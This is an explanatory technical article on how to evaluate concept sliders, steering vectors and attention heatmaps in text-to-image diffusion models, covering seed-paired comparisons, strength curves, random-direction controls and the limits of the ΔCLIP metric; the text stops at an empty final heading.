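# Evaluating Concept Directions and Attention Heatmaps in Diffusion Models

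## Concept directions, attention heatmaps and what is claimed for them

A text-to-image diffusion model is a neural network that generates an image from a written prompt by starting with random noise and removing it in steps. Stable Diffusion, its larger successor SDXL and the newer FLUX models all work this way. Researchers have searched these models for parts that correspond to concepts people recognise, and they report two kinds of finding. A concept direction is a change to the model's weights, activations, text embedding or noise prediction that supposedly raises or lowers one concept in the image, such as age or smiling. An attention heatmap shows how strongly each region of the image attended to a given word during generation. Both are labelled with a concept or word, such as "age" or "dog", and testing whether the label is accurate requires some knowledge of how the model generates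 an image.

### From noise to image

Training starts from real images. The procedure takes an image x₀, mixes it with Gaussian noise ε, and gives the mixture to the network:

xₜ = √ᾱₜ · x₀ + √(1 − ᾱₜ) · ε

The number ᾱₜ falls from nearly 1, where the image is almost clean, to nearly 0, where almost nothing but noise remains. The network sees the mixture xₜ, the noise level t and the caption c, and outputs a guess ε̂(xₜ, c, t) at the noise. Training makes the squared error ‖ε − ε̂‖² small. Anyone who has the guess can rearrange the formula into an estimate of the clean image:

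x̂₀ = (xₜ − √(1 − ᾱₜ) · ε̂) / √ᾱₜ

For example, if one value in an image is 0.80, the noise is −0.40 and ᾱₜ = 0.25 (invented numbers), the noisy value is 0.5 × 0.80 + 0.866 × (−0.40) = 0.054. A noise prediction of exactly −0.40 recovers 0.80. A prediction of −0.30 gives 0.63, so anything that changes the noise prediction also changes the recovered image.

To generate an image, the sampler starts with pure noise. The network predicts the noise, the sampler removes part of it, and the two steps repeat, typically tens of times. Lai, Song and colleagues (2025), in *The Principles of Diffusion Models*, describe this as coarse-to-fine refinement, in which broad structure appears early and detail late. Most well-known models run this process in a compressed space. Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021), in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, trained an encoder that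 shrinks the image to a small grid of numbers, called the latent, ran the diffusion there, and used a decoder to turn the finished latent into pixels. If the encoder shrinks each side by a factor of 8, a 512 × 512 image becomes a 64 × 64 grid.

The denoising network in early models was a U-Net, a convolutional network with attention layers added. Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX.1 use transformers throughout, as *Demystifying Flux Architecture* (2025) recounts. Instead of the noise, many newer models also predict a velocity, which is how the noisy latent should move at each moment. Lai and colleagues show that the two formulations describe the same evolution from noise to data, so most of what follows about noise predictions also applies to velocity predictions.

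It does not apply to every image generator. In *Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation*, Zeng, Subramani and colleagues (2026) studied three models that generate an image piece by piece, as a language model generates words. These models also have concept directions, but they do not predict noise. The researchers note that some proprietary systems have moved towards a similar approach.

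### How the prompt enters, and why the seed matters

A text encoder turns the prompt into a list of vectors, one per token (a word or a piece of a word). In the design of Rombach and colleagues these vectors reach the image through cross-attention layers. Each position in the image produces a query vector, and each token produces a key vector and a value vector. The layer then computes

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) · V

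where Q, K and V stack the queries, keys and values, and d is the length of a key. The softmax turns the match between one position's query and all the keys into weights that add up to 1, and the position receives the average of the value vectors under those weights. For the prompt "dog on grass", a position might put weight 0.7 on "dog", 0.1 on "on" and 0.2 on "grass", and so receive mostly the value vector for "dog".

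Collecting the weight for "dog" at every position gives an attention heatmap. *Prompt-to-Prompt Image Editing with Cross Attention Control* (2022) displayed such maps for each word of a prompt, and they often look convincing, with the bright region on the object. The maps show how much weight a word received, but not how much it changed the picture, because a heavily weighted value vector can be small and later layers can override its contribution.

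The other main input is the random seed, a number that fixes the starting noise. *Good Seed Makes a Good Crop* (2024) measured the seed's influence on two models that are now old, Stable Diffusion 2.0 and SDXL Turbo, using 1,024 seeds and about 46 million images. A classifier given only the finished image identified which of the 1,024 seeds had been used with more than 99.9% accuracy. Some seeds tended to produce greyscale images or images with borders, whatever the prompt. Changing an adjective in the prompt while keeping the seed left the position, size and depth of the main object much the same.

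The same study swapped seeds partway through generation and saw no visible effect. This is not very surprising, because the sampler was DDIM, which in its usual setting draws no noise after the start, so the prompt, settings and starting noise determine the whole image. An image with a direction applied is therefore comparable to one without it only if the two are seed-paired, meaning generated from the same starting noise, prompt and settings. Otherwise, the seed alone could account for a different face.

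### Where directions are found

The simplest concept direction is a difference between noise predictions. Choose a base prompt c ("person"), a positive prompt c₊ ("old person") and a negative prompt c₋ ("young person"). At each step, replace the ordinary prediction with

ε̂(xₜ, c, t) + η · [ε̂(xₜ, c₊, t) − ε̂(xₜ, c₋, t)]

This is the formula for a slider, a direction that can be applied at an adjustable strength and with either sign. It takes the prediction for the positive prompt minus the prediction for the negative one, multiplies the difference by the strength η, and adds the result to the base prediction. The subtraction should cancel whatever "old person" and "young person" have in common and leave what separates them. In the example above, suppose the base prediction is −0.40, the "old" prediction is −0.35 and the "young" prediction is −0.55. The difference is 0.20. At η = 0.5 the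 edited prediction is −0.30, which moves the estimated image value from 0.80 to 0.63. At η = −0.5 the edited prediction is −0.50, and the estimated value rises to 0.97.

*FreeSliders* (Ezra, Zisling and colleagues, 2025) evaluates the formula directly during generation. It runs the network three times per step, once for each prompt, and needs no training. It uses only the base prompt for the first steps, so that the main content is established before the edit begins.

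The older and better-known method stores the same change in the model's weights. Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues (2023), in *Concept Sliders*, used a low-rank adapter, usually abbreviated LoRA. It leaves a weight matrix W₀ frozen and adds a correction made from two thin matrices:

W = W₀ + α · BA

For a 1,280 × 1,280 matrix and rank 4, B and A together hold 10,240 numbers, compared with about 1.6 million in the full matrix. During training, the adapted model partly denoises random noise under the base prompt. The frozen original model then makes its three predictions for the resulting noisy latent, and the slider formula combines them into a target. Training adjusts A and B until the adapted model outputs that target when its prompt is only "person". Afterwards the user can raise α, lower it or make it negative without retraining or extra passes through the network. For concepts that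 are hard to describe in words, such as the shape of an eyebrow, the authors trained on a few before-and-after image pairs instead of prompts.

Edit strength is the number that multiplies a direction, whether it is written as η, α or something else. Its units are arbitrary. Chen, Wei and Yin (2026) point out in *Measured Sliders* that equal coefficients on two sliders may not produce comparable effects.

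Some methods find directions first and name them afterwards. *SliderSpace* (Gandikota, Wu and colleagues, 2025) generated about 5,000 images from one prompt by varying the seed, computed the main axes along which the images differed, and trained one adapter per axis. A language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then labelled the adapters from a few example pairs, so each label is a guess about what the adapter does.

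Directions in activations, the intermediate vectors inside the network, need no new weights. A steering vector v changes an activation h during generation:

h′ = h + α · v

Researchers usually compute v by running the model on inputs that differ only in the concept and subtracting one average activation from the other. Gaintseva, Oncescu and colleagues (2025) did this in *CASteer* with prompt pairs such as "a picture of a man" with and without "baroque style". They recorded the output of every cross-attention layer at every denoising step, averaged it over the image, and took the difference to get a separate vector for each layer and step. Subtracting these vectors suppresses the concept.

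A sparse autoencoder (SAE) produces thousands of candidate directions at once. It is a second network, trained to rewrite an activation x as a sum of few features:

x ≈ b + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ

Here b is a constant vector, almost all the coefficients z are zero for any given x, and each feature i has its own direction dᵢ. A researcher works out what a feature stands for by looking at the image patches where its coefficient is largest. In *D-Scope*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) kept the 64 strongest patches per feature and used them to match features to a text query such as "red dress". They then added the matching direction inside the region of the dress, keeping the prompt, noise and sampling settings unchanged.

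The remaining place to intervene is the text embedding, before the prompt affects the image. *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (2025) trained an SAE on Stable Diffusion's text encoder and altered single features there. *SHIFT* (2026) steers newer flow-based transformers at both the text embedding and the text tokens inside the transformer. It builds its steering vectors from prompt pairs such as "an elephant" and "an elephant in cyberpunk style".

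### Three claims behind one label

Suppose someone publishes an "age" slider. The label suggests that the slider changes apparent age, leaves everything else alone, and corresponds to something the model uses when it generates images of old and young people. Published work often treats these as a single claim, although each could be true while the others are false.

The slider's target effect is to make people look older at positive strengths and younger at negative ones. The evidence for it is seed-paired images over many prompts and seeds, with apparent age measured by an age estimator, human raters, or a vision-language judge (a model that answers questions about images). Hand-picked faces show only that the slider works in some cases.

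Specificity is the degree to which the slider changes age without changing other things. When Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues trained an age slider from "old" and "young" prompts alone, it also changed the apparent race of the people in some images. This can happen because the subtraction in the slider formula keeps every difference between the model's typical old person and its typical young person, including any difference in ethnicity. A test that measured only age would not detect the change in race.

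The remedy, as Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues (2024) explain on the project page for *Concept Sliders*, is to use several prompt pairs that each hold an attribute fixed, for instance "Asian young person" and "Asian old person", and to sum the differences:

ε̂(xₜ, c, t) + η · Σₚ [ε̂(xₜ, (c₊, p), t) − ε̂(xₜ, (c₋, p), t)]

where p runs over the attributes to preserve. This reduced the side effect without removing it, and it protects only what somebody thought to put on the list. The same limit applies to the evidence. A specificity claim needs measurements of the things that should have stayed the same, in the edited image and in images of other concepts, and it reaches no further than the attributes measured. People who use sliders as tools have met the problem in practice. To build training data for an image editor, the developers of *VIBE* (2026) generated pairs with Concept Sliders,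 then required that the estimated gender stay the same and, for sliders other than age, that the estimated age move by no more than three years.

Even a strong and specific slider may be weak evidence of how the unmodified model represents age. An adapter adds new weights to the model. It shows that a small change is enough to make faces older, but the original model may produce an old face from the words "old man" in a different way. To support the claim that the model itself uses a direction, a researcher has to remove that direction from the model's own computation while it generates "a portrait of an old man", then check whether the man looks younger and whether removing a random direction of the same size has less effect. This tests causal faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation correctly predicts what happens when the thing it identifies is changed or removed. Whether the model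 itself uses the direction may not matter much to someone who only wants to edit pictures.

An SAE feature can respond reliably to wrinkled skin even if adding its direction to the activations does nothing useful. Xu and colleagues therefore treat interpreting a feature and using it to control generation as separate questions, and test the second by intervention.

Heatmaps raise the same issue. *Attention Sinks in Diffusion Transformers* (2026) reports the effect of masking sinks, which are tokens that receive an outsized share of attention. With the prompt and seed fixed, masking sinks changed layout, colour and viewpoint more than masking an equal number of random tokens did. The prompted concept still appeared in the image, although the attention weights, if read as a guide to where the concept came from, would have predicted its loss.

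### Three common measurements

Much of this literature uses three automatic scores. All three are computed from finished images, so none can show by itself that the model uses a direction.

The CLIP score measures how similar an image is to a text. CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions, turns each into a vector, and the score is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, often multiplied by 100. ΔCLIP, a common measure of target effect, is the score of the edited image minus the score of the original, both against a text that describes the intended edit, such as "old person".

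LPIPS measures the distance between two images by comparing their features in several layers of a pretrained neural network, with weights fitted to human judgements of similarity. It is zero for identical images and grows with visible difference, whether that difference is intended, such as added wrinkles, or unintended, such as a changed background.

FID compares two sets of images by fitting a Gaussian distribution to the neural-network features of each set and computing the distance between the two Gaussians from their means and covariances. A lower FID means the sets are more alike. For scale, in *Good Seed Makes a Good Crop*, images generated from the best and worst of 1,024 seeds had FIDs of 21.60 and 31.97 against real photographs, using the same Stable Diffusion 2.0 model.

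## Setting up a fair comparison: paired images, edit strength and controls

Before computing any score, an evaluator has to choose seeds, prompts, edit strengths, the denoising step at which the edit begins, and a baseline. These choices can determine which of two methods looks better.

### Pairing the images

Seed-pairing removes most of the variation that comes from the starting noise, and the gain is easy to calculate. Suppose an age slider raises the CLIP score against "old person" by 0.5 points on average, on the scale multiplied by 100, and that scores vary between images with a standard deviation of 2.5 (all numbers here are invented). With 100 original and 100 edited images from different seeds, the standard error of the difference is

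√(2.5²/100 + 2.5²/100) ≈ 0.35

The 95% confidence interval is 0.5 ± 0.69, which includes zero. If the images are seed-paired and the two scores in a pair have a correlation of 0.8, the standard error is

√(2 × 2.5² × (1 − 0.8)/100) ≈ 0.16

and the interval runs from 0.19 to 0.81. Without pairing, the same precision would take 500 images in each group. The advantage shrinks at high edit strengths, because the edited image resembles the original less and the correlation falls. Samplers that add fresh noise at every step also need the same noise draws in both runs, or the pairing is only partial.

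A paired comparison assumes that the two images are identical when the edit does nothing, which is worth checking. *Attention Sinks in Diffusion Transformers* did this by generating 100 images with its modified attention code installed but the intervention switched off, and all of them matched the unmodified model's images pixel for pixel. *SteeringDiffusion* (Wu and Summa, 2026) ran a similar check on a method that adjusts activations to add an artistic style, and found no difference from the base model at zero strength beyond rounding error. If a check like this fails, some of the apparent edit comes from the software itself.

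Counting images can also overstate the amount of evidence. Ezra and colleagues used 700 images per concept, from 100 seeds at seven strengths, but the seven images from one seed share a layout and are not independent. The sample size is closer to 100 per concept, all from a single base prompt. The attention-sink study spread its main test over 553 prompts, with one seed each. That design is better for a claim about prompts in general, because more seeds for a prompt such as "a person" only make the result for that prompt more precise.

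### Choosing the prompts

A direction should work on prompts that weren't used to build it. Gandikota and colleagues tried their "person" sliders on "doctor", "man", "woman" and "barista". Ezra and colleagues, by contrast, built and scored their age slider with the same sentences. Their measure of range compares the images with the positive sentence, "A realistic image of a person, very old, aged, wrinkly", so a high score could partly reflect the wording rather than age.

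Another problem with the negative prompt is that it includes "detailed facial features, clear skin" but nothing about youth. A slider could score well at that end by smoothing skin without making anybody look younger. Scoring the same images against "a young person", or with an age estimator, would detect this.

Test prompts also differ in how much room they leave for the edit. "A portrait of a doctor" leaves age open, while "a portrait of a ten-year-old" contradicts a slider set to "old". Suppose, for illustration, that the slider adds 20 years to the doctor and 2 years to the child. The average of 11 years describes neither case, and the slider would look much stronger in a study with mostly open prompts than in one with mostly contradictory prompts. Each type should have separate results, as should prompts that already name the attribute, such as "an old man", where there may be little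 left to add.

### Comparing methods along a curve

Sometimes a single edit strength is enough to compare two methods. On SDXL, Gandikota and colleagues reported a ΔCLIP of 7.60 and an LPIPS of 0.09 for a "rusty" slider, compared with 7.67 and 0.25 for Prompt-to-Prompt, which edits through the attention maps. The target effects are almost equal, so we can compare the LPIPS values directly.

Stronger edits usually change more of the image. Suppose that at strength 1, slider A has a ΔCLIP of 2 and an LPIPS of 0.05, while slider B has 4 and 0.15 (invented numbers). B has the larger target effect, but A preserves more of the image. If A at strength 2 reaches a ΔCLIP of 4 with an LPIPS of only 0.11, then A is better at that level of effect, and the difference at strength 1 only reflected the sliders' different units of strength.

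The solution is to run each method at many strengths and plot target effect against side effects, with one point per strength. An evaluator can then compare methods at the same target effect or the same level of side effects. Wu and Summa did this for their method and a LoRA adapter, both trained on Art Nouveau images for Stable Diffusion 1.5. They measured preservation as the CLIP similarity between the edited and original images, and style shift as the gain in similarity to a set of reference images in that style.

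| Preservation, steering | Preservation, LoRA | Style shift, steering | Style shift, LoRA | Reported gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.974 (strength 0.5) | 0.972 (strength 0.25) | 0.0125 | 0.0094 | 33% |
| 0.931 (strength 1.0) | 0.930 (strength 0.5) | 0.0240 | 0.0170 | 41% |
| 0.867 (strength 1.5) | 0.877 (strength 0.75) | 0.0449 | 0.0249 | 80% |

LoRA changed the image as much as steering did at half the nominal strength. In the last row, steering preserved less of the original, so the match is not very close and favours steering on style. Linear interpolation between steering's last two points gives a style shift of about 0.042 at a preservation of 0.877, which puts the gain at a fairer figure of about 67%. Steering still does better, but this result is about artistic style, and the measures of style and preservation both depend on CLIP.

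A curve also shows the strength at which a method starts to fail. LoRA's preservation dropped sharply between strengths 0.75 and 1.0. With a differently scaled version of LoRA, raising the effective strength from 1.25 to 1.50 reduced the style shift from 0.035 to 0.027 and did more damage to the image, with LPIPS rising from 0.377 to 0.489. The curve needs points at negative strengths too. Gandikota and colleagues plotted 15 sliders at 12 strengths and found roughly symmetrical effects for concepts with a natural opposite, such as expensive and cheap, but a cut-off negative range for concepts such as glasses, where there is little to remove once the glasses are gone.

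Sometimes two methods' curves cover separate ranges of preservation, so the methods can be compared only at equal edit effect. *FlowSlider* (2026) plots edit effect against four measures of preservation, and its strongest setting preserved more of the source image than the weakest settings of two rivals, Kontinuous Kontext and SliderEdit. The rivals may preserve less partly because their pipelines change an image even at zero strength, and a no-edit run would measure that change.

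*Kontinuous Kontext* (2025) plots image similarity against edit strength and treats a straight-line decline as ideal. This is a reasonable standard for how a control feels to use, but a straight line is little evidence of a good direction, because relabelling the strengths can straighten or bend the line without changing any images. Relabelling does not affect a plot of target effect against side effects.

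Giving every direction the same length does not make edit strengths fully comparable. *Attention, May I Have Your Decision?* (2026) scales each steering vector to length 1 and then multiplies it by a strength α, but a change of length 1 matters more in a layer with small activations than in one with large activations. Classifier-free guidance, a standard technique, runs the network with and without the prompt and multiplies the difference between the two predictions by a guidance scale. The paper applies the vector only in the run with the prompt, so the guidance scale also multiplies the vector's effect, and the same α does more at a higher guidance scale.

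FreeSliders, the method of Ezra and colleagues, does not multiply its direction by the guidance scale. At their guidance scale of 7.5, replacing the negative prompt with the positive one would change the noise prediction by 7.5 times the difference between the two prompts' predictions for the same noisy latent. Moving the slider across its whole default range, from −3 to 3, changes the noise prediction by only 6 times that difference. This may be one reason Ezra and colleagues found the default range too narrow for some concepts.

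### Picking the best strength

Keeping only the best image from each seed after a sweep inflates the measured effect, because the highest score is partly luck. Suppose a direction has no effect and the measured ΔCLIP at each of seven strengths is random error with a standard deviation of 1. If the errors are independent, the highest of the seven will average 1.35. With five strengths the average would be 1.16, and with twenty, 1.87. Images from one seed have correlated errors, so the real inflation is smaller, but adding more seeds does not remove it.

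Best-of-sweep results are useful for showing what someone can get by trying several strengths and choosing a favourite, provided every method gets the same number of attempts. Estimating what the direction typically does requires choosing a strength on one set of prompts and seeds and testing it on another. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026), a study of language models, follows this pattern, freezing 109 combinations of settings before testing on held-out data.

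Ezra and colleagues automated the choice. For each concept, their procedure generates images at strengths 0, 0.5, 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 and computes

r(η) = a(x_η, c) / d(x₀, x_η)

where a is the CLIP score of the edited image x_η against the concept prompt c, and d is its LPIPS distance from the unedited image x₀. The procedure selects the largest strength at which r is still above 1, then repeats the search for negative strengths. The distance is there because badly degraded images can still score well on CLIP. A second stage respaces the intermediate strengths so that each step produces a similar change in CLIP score. With 30 samples at 13 strengths this takes 390 generations, or 31 minutes per concept on the authors' hardware, longer than the 22 minutes needed to train a Concept Slider.

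The two scores have different units, so the threshold of 1 is not a natural balance point. If the CLIP score is a plain cosine, a typical value might be 0.25, and LPIPS would reach the threshold at 0.25. If the score is multiplied by 100, the same image scores 25, LPIPS never comes near that, and the rule always selects 16. The paper defines the score as a cosine similarity but reports average ranges of 2 to 3 points, and two cosines can differ by at most 2.

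Neither reading fits all the results. For the lipstick concept, automatic selection reduced the range of Concept Sliders from 1.22 to 0.11 and the average LPIPS from 0.02 to 0.00. It seems to have selected very small strengths, even though the ratio at an LPIPS of 0.02 would be far above 1 on either scale. Some rescaling omitted from the formula could explain this mismatch.

The numerator is also a problem because it includes the CLIP score the image had before the edit. An unedited photograph of a person already scores fairly high against "old person". If an edit raises that score from 0.22 to 0.27 while LPIPS goes from 0 to 0.40 (invented numbers), almost all the change in the ratio comes from LPIPS. The rule then works roughly as a cap on visible change, and stating the cap directly would be clearer. Alternatively, the numerator could be the gain in CLIP score, with both the gain and the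 LPIPS divided by the values that an ordinary prompt change produces. A ratio of 1 would then mean that the slider produces as much target effect per unit of visible change as rewriting the prompt does.

Strength selection had a large influence on the published ranking. Ezra and colleagues combine range, preservation and smoothness into an overall score, and for images they report:

| Method | Default strengths | Selected strengths |
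|---|---|---|
| FreeSliders | 3.04 | 3.56 |
| Concept Sliders | 2.26 | 3.11 |

Selecting edit strengths raised Concept Sliders' score by 0.85, which is more than the 0.45 gap between Concept Sliders and FreeSliders when both used selected strengths. Concept Sliders with selected strengths scored slightly higher than FreeSliders with the defaults. The main benchmark used default or selected strengths for each method, "whichever performs better", so Concept Sliders, the older method, at least had the same choice of strengths as FreeSliders.

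### When the edit starts

Layout forms in the first denoising steps, so a method that edits only later steps will preserve it almost regardless of the direction applied. Some of the method's apparent specificity therefore comes from the timing of the edit rather than from the direction.

Gandikota and colleagues set the adapter's strength to zero for the early steps. They measured the effect of the starting step on 2,500 images, keeping the slider strength otherwise fixed. Starting later lowered LPIPS but weakened the edit. They found the best compromise in starting the slider at around timestep 750 to 850, counting down from 1,000 at pure noise. The delay also lets a user raise the strength further before the image becomes incoherent.

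Ezra and colleagues did not use equal delays in their comparison. FreeSliders started after 15 of 50 steps, while the LoRA sliders started at timestep 800, or after about 10 steps if the steps were evenly spaced. The longer delay may explain part of the difference in average LPIPS, which was 0.018 for FreeSliders and 0.062 for Concept Sliders. It is unlikely to explain FreeSliders' wider range (2.85 against 2.54), because a later start usually weakens an edit.

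The same concern applies to Wu and Summa's results. Their method uses a gate to suppress steering in the early steps, and removing the gate disrupted image content at high strengths. Unless the LoRA adapter had a similar gate, some of their method's advantage in the matched comparison comes from the timing of the steering.

Timing is not the whole explanation, however. One baseline in *Concept Sliders* also left the early steps alone, starting with the standard prompt and adding "old person" to the guidance only later. For age, it had a ΔCLIP of 3.14 and an LPIPS of 0.13, whereas the slider did better on both measures, with 3.93 and 0.06. This comparison covers only one strength, though. A full comparison would start every method at the same step and repeat the curves for a few starting steps.

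### What to compare the edit with

The no-edit condition provides the unedited image in each pair, and it can also show what values a metric takes when nothing of interest has changed. In the attention-sink study, two sets of images generated with the same settings but different seeds had an FID of 115, and changing the sampler's scheduler gave an FID of 331. Without these reference values, a reader might take an FID of 115 after an intervention as a sign of serious damage.

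Changing the prompt from "a person" to "an old person" with the same seed shows what a user can achieve without any special method. Adding wordings such as "middle-aged" and "very old" gives a rough curve, which belongs on the same plot as the sliders' curves. If a slider's curve is no better than the prompt curve, the slider's remaining advantage is convenience.

A random direction of equal size tests something else, namely whether the named direction matters or whether any disturbance of that size would do. Pushing activations hard in an arbitrary direction may roughen skin texture, and an age estimator may read rough skin as old. For a steering vector v, the simplest control is

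v_random = ‖v‖ · z / ‖z‖

where z is a vector of independent Gaussian numbers. The evaluator applies it in the same layers, at the same steps and strengths, and with the same seeds as v. For a LoRA slider, the equivalent is a random weight change of the same rank and overall size. For a slider that adds a difference between noise predictions, a difference between two unrelated prompts, scaled to the same length, is more suitable than pure noise, which would simply make the image noisy.

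Some of the most detailed work on such controls concerns language models. *How Far Can You Steer?* reports that steering increased the intended behaviour by 0.124 on average, compared with 0.001 for random directions of the same size. In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026), however, a single random direction lowered the target outcome by 6.6 percentage points at one strength and 7.8 at double that strength. Compared with this random direction at the lower strength, the real direction raised the outcome by 23.7 points when steering one way and lowered it by 17.8 when steering the other. Compared with no steering, the same figures imply a rise of about 17 points and a fall of about 24, so the choice of control changes which effect looks larger.

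The comparison therefore needs more than one random direction. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) uses five, holds each fixed across all test items, and reports how much the result varies between directions.

Equal size is also a fairly weak requirement. In a space of 1,280 dimensions, a random direction has a typical cosine of only about 0.03 with any given direction, so most of the push may go into dimensions that hardly affect the output. *SteerCheck* (2026) adds two stricter controls. One draws random directions from the eight dimensions along which the activations vary most. The other keeps the contrast pairs used to build the steering vector but flips the sign of each pair's difference at random before averaging:

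v_flipped = (1/n) · Σᵢ sᵢdᵢ, where each sᵢ is +1 or −1

Randomly flipping the signs of the pair differences before averaging keeps the same material and method of construction but scrambles which side is "old" and which is "young". The average may need rescaling to the length of v, because differences with opposite signs partly cancel. This control requires a fair number of pairs. With four pairs, 2 of the 16 possible sign combinations give back the original direction or its exact opposite, because all the signs agree. The control cannot be used for a slider built from one pair of prompts.

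Random directions can also be matched to the real direction by how much they disturb the model's output, instead of by size. *How Far Can You Steer?* scales random directions to disturb the output on unrelated prompts as much as the real direction does, and steering kept its advantage over these too. For images, one could scale a random direction until it produces the same LPIPS as the slider, then compare the change in age. The attention-sink study used random masking for the same purpose.

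### Confidence intervals and equivalence margins

Every average along the curve needs a confidence interval. A common method is the bootstrap, which involves drawing prompts at random with replacement until the new sample is as large as the original, recomputing the average paired difference, and repeating this about 1,000 times. The interval is the range that contains the middle 95% of the results. All the images from one prompt should stay together during resampling, or the interval will be too narrow.

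A specificity claim, that an edit left some attribute unchanged, needs a further check. The evaluator has to decide in advance how large a change is negligible, then check that the whole interval for the measured change lies within that margin. It is not enough for the interval to include zero, because a small, noisy experiment can produce such an interval even if the attribute changed considerably.

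The attention-sink study set its margin at 0.002 on the cosine scale of CLIP scores, or 0.2 points when scores are multiplied by 100. On the 553 prompts, masking the most attended token in one layer changed the score by −0.0005, with an interval from −0.0017 to +0.0007, which is inside the margin. Masking the top five changed it by +0.0011, with an interval from +0.0003 to +0.0020. This change is statistically significant (p = 0.01) but still counts as negligible under the rule, though its interval reaches the edge of the margin.

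The smaller tests in the same study are less convincing. With 32 prompts, completely suppressing attention to the first token changed the score by −0.0001, but the interval ran from −0.0034 to +0.0025. The researchers called the response practically flat because the intervals included zero and the averages stayed below 0.002. By the stricter test, the data can't rule out a change larger than the margin.

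They based the margin on the variation between seeds and the precision available with 553 prompts. This shows what the experiment could detect, which may not be what a viewer would notice. A margin based on human judgements would be easier to defend. Any narrow margin requires many image pairs. In the example at the start of this section, 100 seed-paired images gave an interval of ±0.31 points. Fitting the interval inside a margin of 0.2 would take at least 240 pairs, even if the measured difference were zero.

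## Measuring whether the named concept changed

The formula for ΔCLIP, the usual measure of target effect, is

ΔCLIP = 100 · [cos(f(x_η), g(c)) − cos(f(x₀), g(c))]

Here f and g are CLIP's image and text encoders, c is the text describing the edit, and x₀ and x_η are the original and edited images. CLIP's vectors have hundreds of entries, but this example uses three. Suppose the vector for "old person" is (0.6, 0.8, 0), the vector for the original image is (0.30, 0.05, 0.953) and the vector for the edited image is (0.35, 0.06, 0.935). Each has length 1 after rounding, so the cosine of two vectors is the sum of the products of their corresponding entries. The original image scores 0.6 × 0.30 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.220 and the edited image scores 0.6 × 0.35 + 0.8 × 0.06 = 0.258. Multiplying the difference by 100 gives a ΔCLIP of 3.8.

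ΔCLIP depends on how strongly CLIP's vectors react to age, to the wording of the text and to everything else in the picture, so a ΔCLIP of 3.8 doesn't correspond to any number of years. Readers can compare two methods on the same concept with the same text, but a higher ΔCLIP for rust than for age doesn't mean the rust slider is stronger.

### The 2023 comparison with Prompt-to-Prompt

Gandikota and colleagues generated 2,500 edited images per concept, at a single positive strength, and compared Concept Sliders with Prompt-to-Prompt. For Prompt-to-Prompt, they added a word to the prompt, changing "picture of person" to "picture of old person".

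| Concept | ΔCLIP, slider | ΔCLIP, Prompt-to-Prompt | LPIPS, slider | LPIPS, Prompt-to-Prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 3.93 | 1.10 | 0.06 | 0.15 |
| Hair | 5.59 | 3.45 | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| Sky | 1.56 | 0.43 | 0.13 | 0.15 |
| Rusty | 7.60 | 7.67 | 0.09 | 0.25 |

The sliders had a larger target effect on three of the four concepts and changed the image less on all four, as measured by LPIPS. The paper describes the sliders' CLIP scores as consistently higher, but "rusty" is an exception. It gives no confidence intervals for these results, though sampling error is probably small. If single scores have a standard deviation of 2.5 and paired scores have a correlation of 0.8, as in the earlier invented example, the confidence interval for a difference between two methods would be about ±0.09 with 2,500 images each. The gap of 0.07 for "rusty" would be within that interval, and the other gaps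 would be far outside it.

A bigger uncertainty is whether the two methods were set to comparable strengths. The authors chose the slider's strength, while the word "old" fixed the size of the Prompt-to-Prompt edit, and "very old" might have narrowed the gap. The implementation also seems to matter a lot. When Ezra and colleagues ran Prompt-to-Prompt on Stable Diffusion 1.4 for their 2025 benchmark, the images for age and lipstick did not change at all at the default settings.

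ΔCLIP was also a poor indicator of side effects. When Gandikota and colleagues retrained the age slider without the prompt pairs that hold race and gender fixed, its ΔCLIP fell only from 3.93 to 3.39, while the share of images in which the person's race or gender changed rose from 0.10 to 0.36. This share was 0.33 for Prompt-to-Prompt. When they instead removed the low-rank constraint, the slider's ΔCLIP was 3.18 and the share was 0.19.

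Researchers still use the measure. *Text Slider* (Chiu, Fang and Chen, 2026) places low-rank adapters in the text encoder instead of the denoising network. It reports ΔCLIP and LPIPS for age, smile, curly hair and chubbiness at five strengths, which range from 0 to 0.4 for its own sliders and from 0 to 4 for Concept Sliders. Testing five strengths is better than testing one, but none is negative, so the results do not show whether the age slider can also make people look younger.

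### What goes wrong when ΔCLIP is averaged

Ezra and colleagues object that ΔCLIP can rank the worse of two sliders higher. To use invented numbers, one age slider might raise the CLIP score by 6 at strengths 1, 2 and 3, while another raises it by 2, 4 and 6. The first has the higher average ΔCLIP (6 versus 4), but it reaches its full effect at strength 1, so only the second can make a face slightly older.

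They also object that averaging the score changes can hide a slider that works in only one direction. With equal numbers of negative and positive strengths, a slider that changes the score by 6 points at every negative strength and by nothing at the positive ones has the same average, 3 points, as a slider that changes it by 3 points at every strength.

The evidence for these objections consists of example images. Ezra and colleagues write that ΔCLIP often disagrees with human perception, and they show pairs of sliders for age, glasses and a cluttered room in which the one with the higher ΔCLIP looks worse. They report no human ratings of these sliders. The examples show that ΔCLIP can pick the wrong slider, which is unsurprising given the arithmetic above, but they give little indication of how often it would do so in a large comparison. One could measure this by showing raters complete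 strips of images from many pairs of sliders and counting how often they prefer the slider with the higher score.

A plot of ΔCLIP against strength avoids both objections because it shows any sudden jump, or any half of the strength range where ΔCLIP barely changes. Reducing the plot to one number hides these features. A slider that works in only one direction isn't always defective, since some concepts, such as glasses, have no natural opposite.

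The averaged form has a further problem, which Ezra and colleagues do not raise. They define it as

ΔCLIP_avg = (1/|S|) · Σ |a(x_η, c₊) − a(x₀, c₊)|

where S is the set of nonzero strengths, a is the CLIP score and c₊ is the positive prompt. The absolute value is there because a working slider should lower the score against "old person" at negative strengths, and without it the two halves would cancel. But the absolute value also throws away the direction of the change at positive strengths. A slider that makes people look younger when set to "old" gets the same score as one that works.

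Averaging the absolute change in each image's CLIP score gives even aimless edits a positive ΔCLIP. Suppose an edit shuffles backgrounds and clothing, so that each image's score moves up or down at random with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1.6 points. The expected ΔCLIP is then 1.6 × √(2/π) ≈ 1.3, which is higher than Prompt-to-Prompt's 1.10 for age in the 2023 comparison. (The 2023 figures come from one positive strength, so they didn't need an absolute value.) The simplest remedy is to keep the sign and report positive and negative strengths separately.

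### Conceptual range

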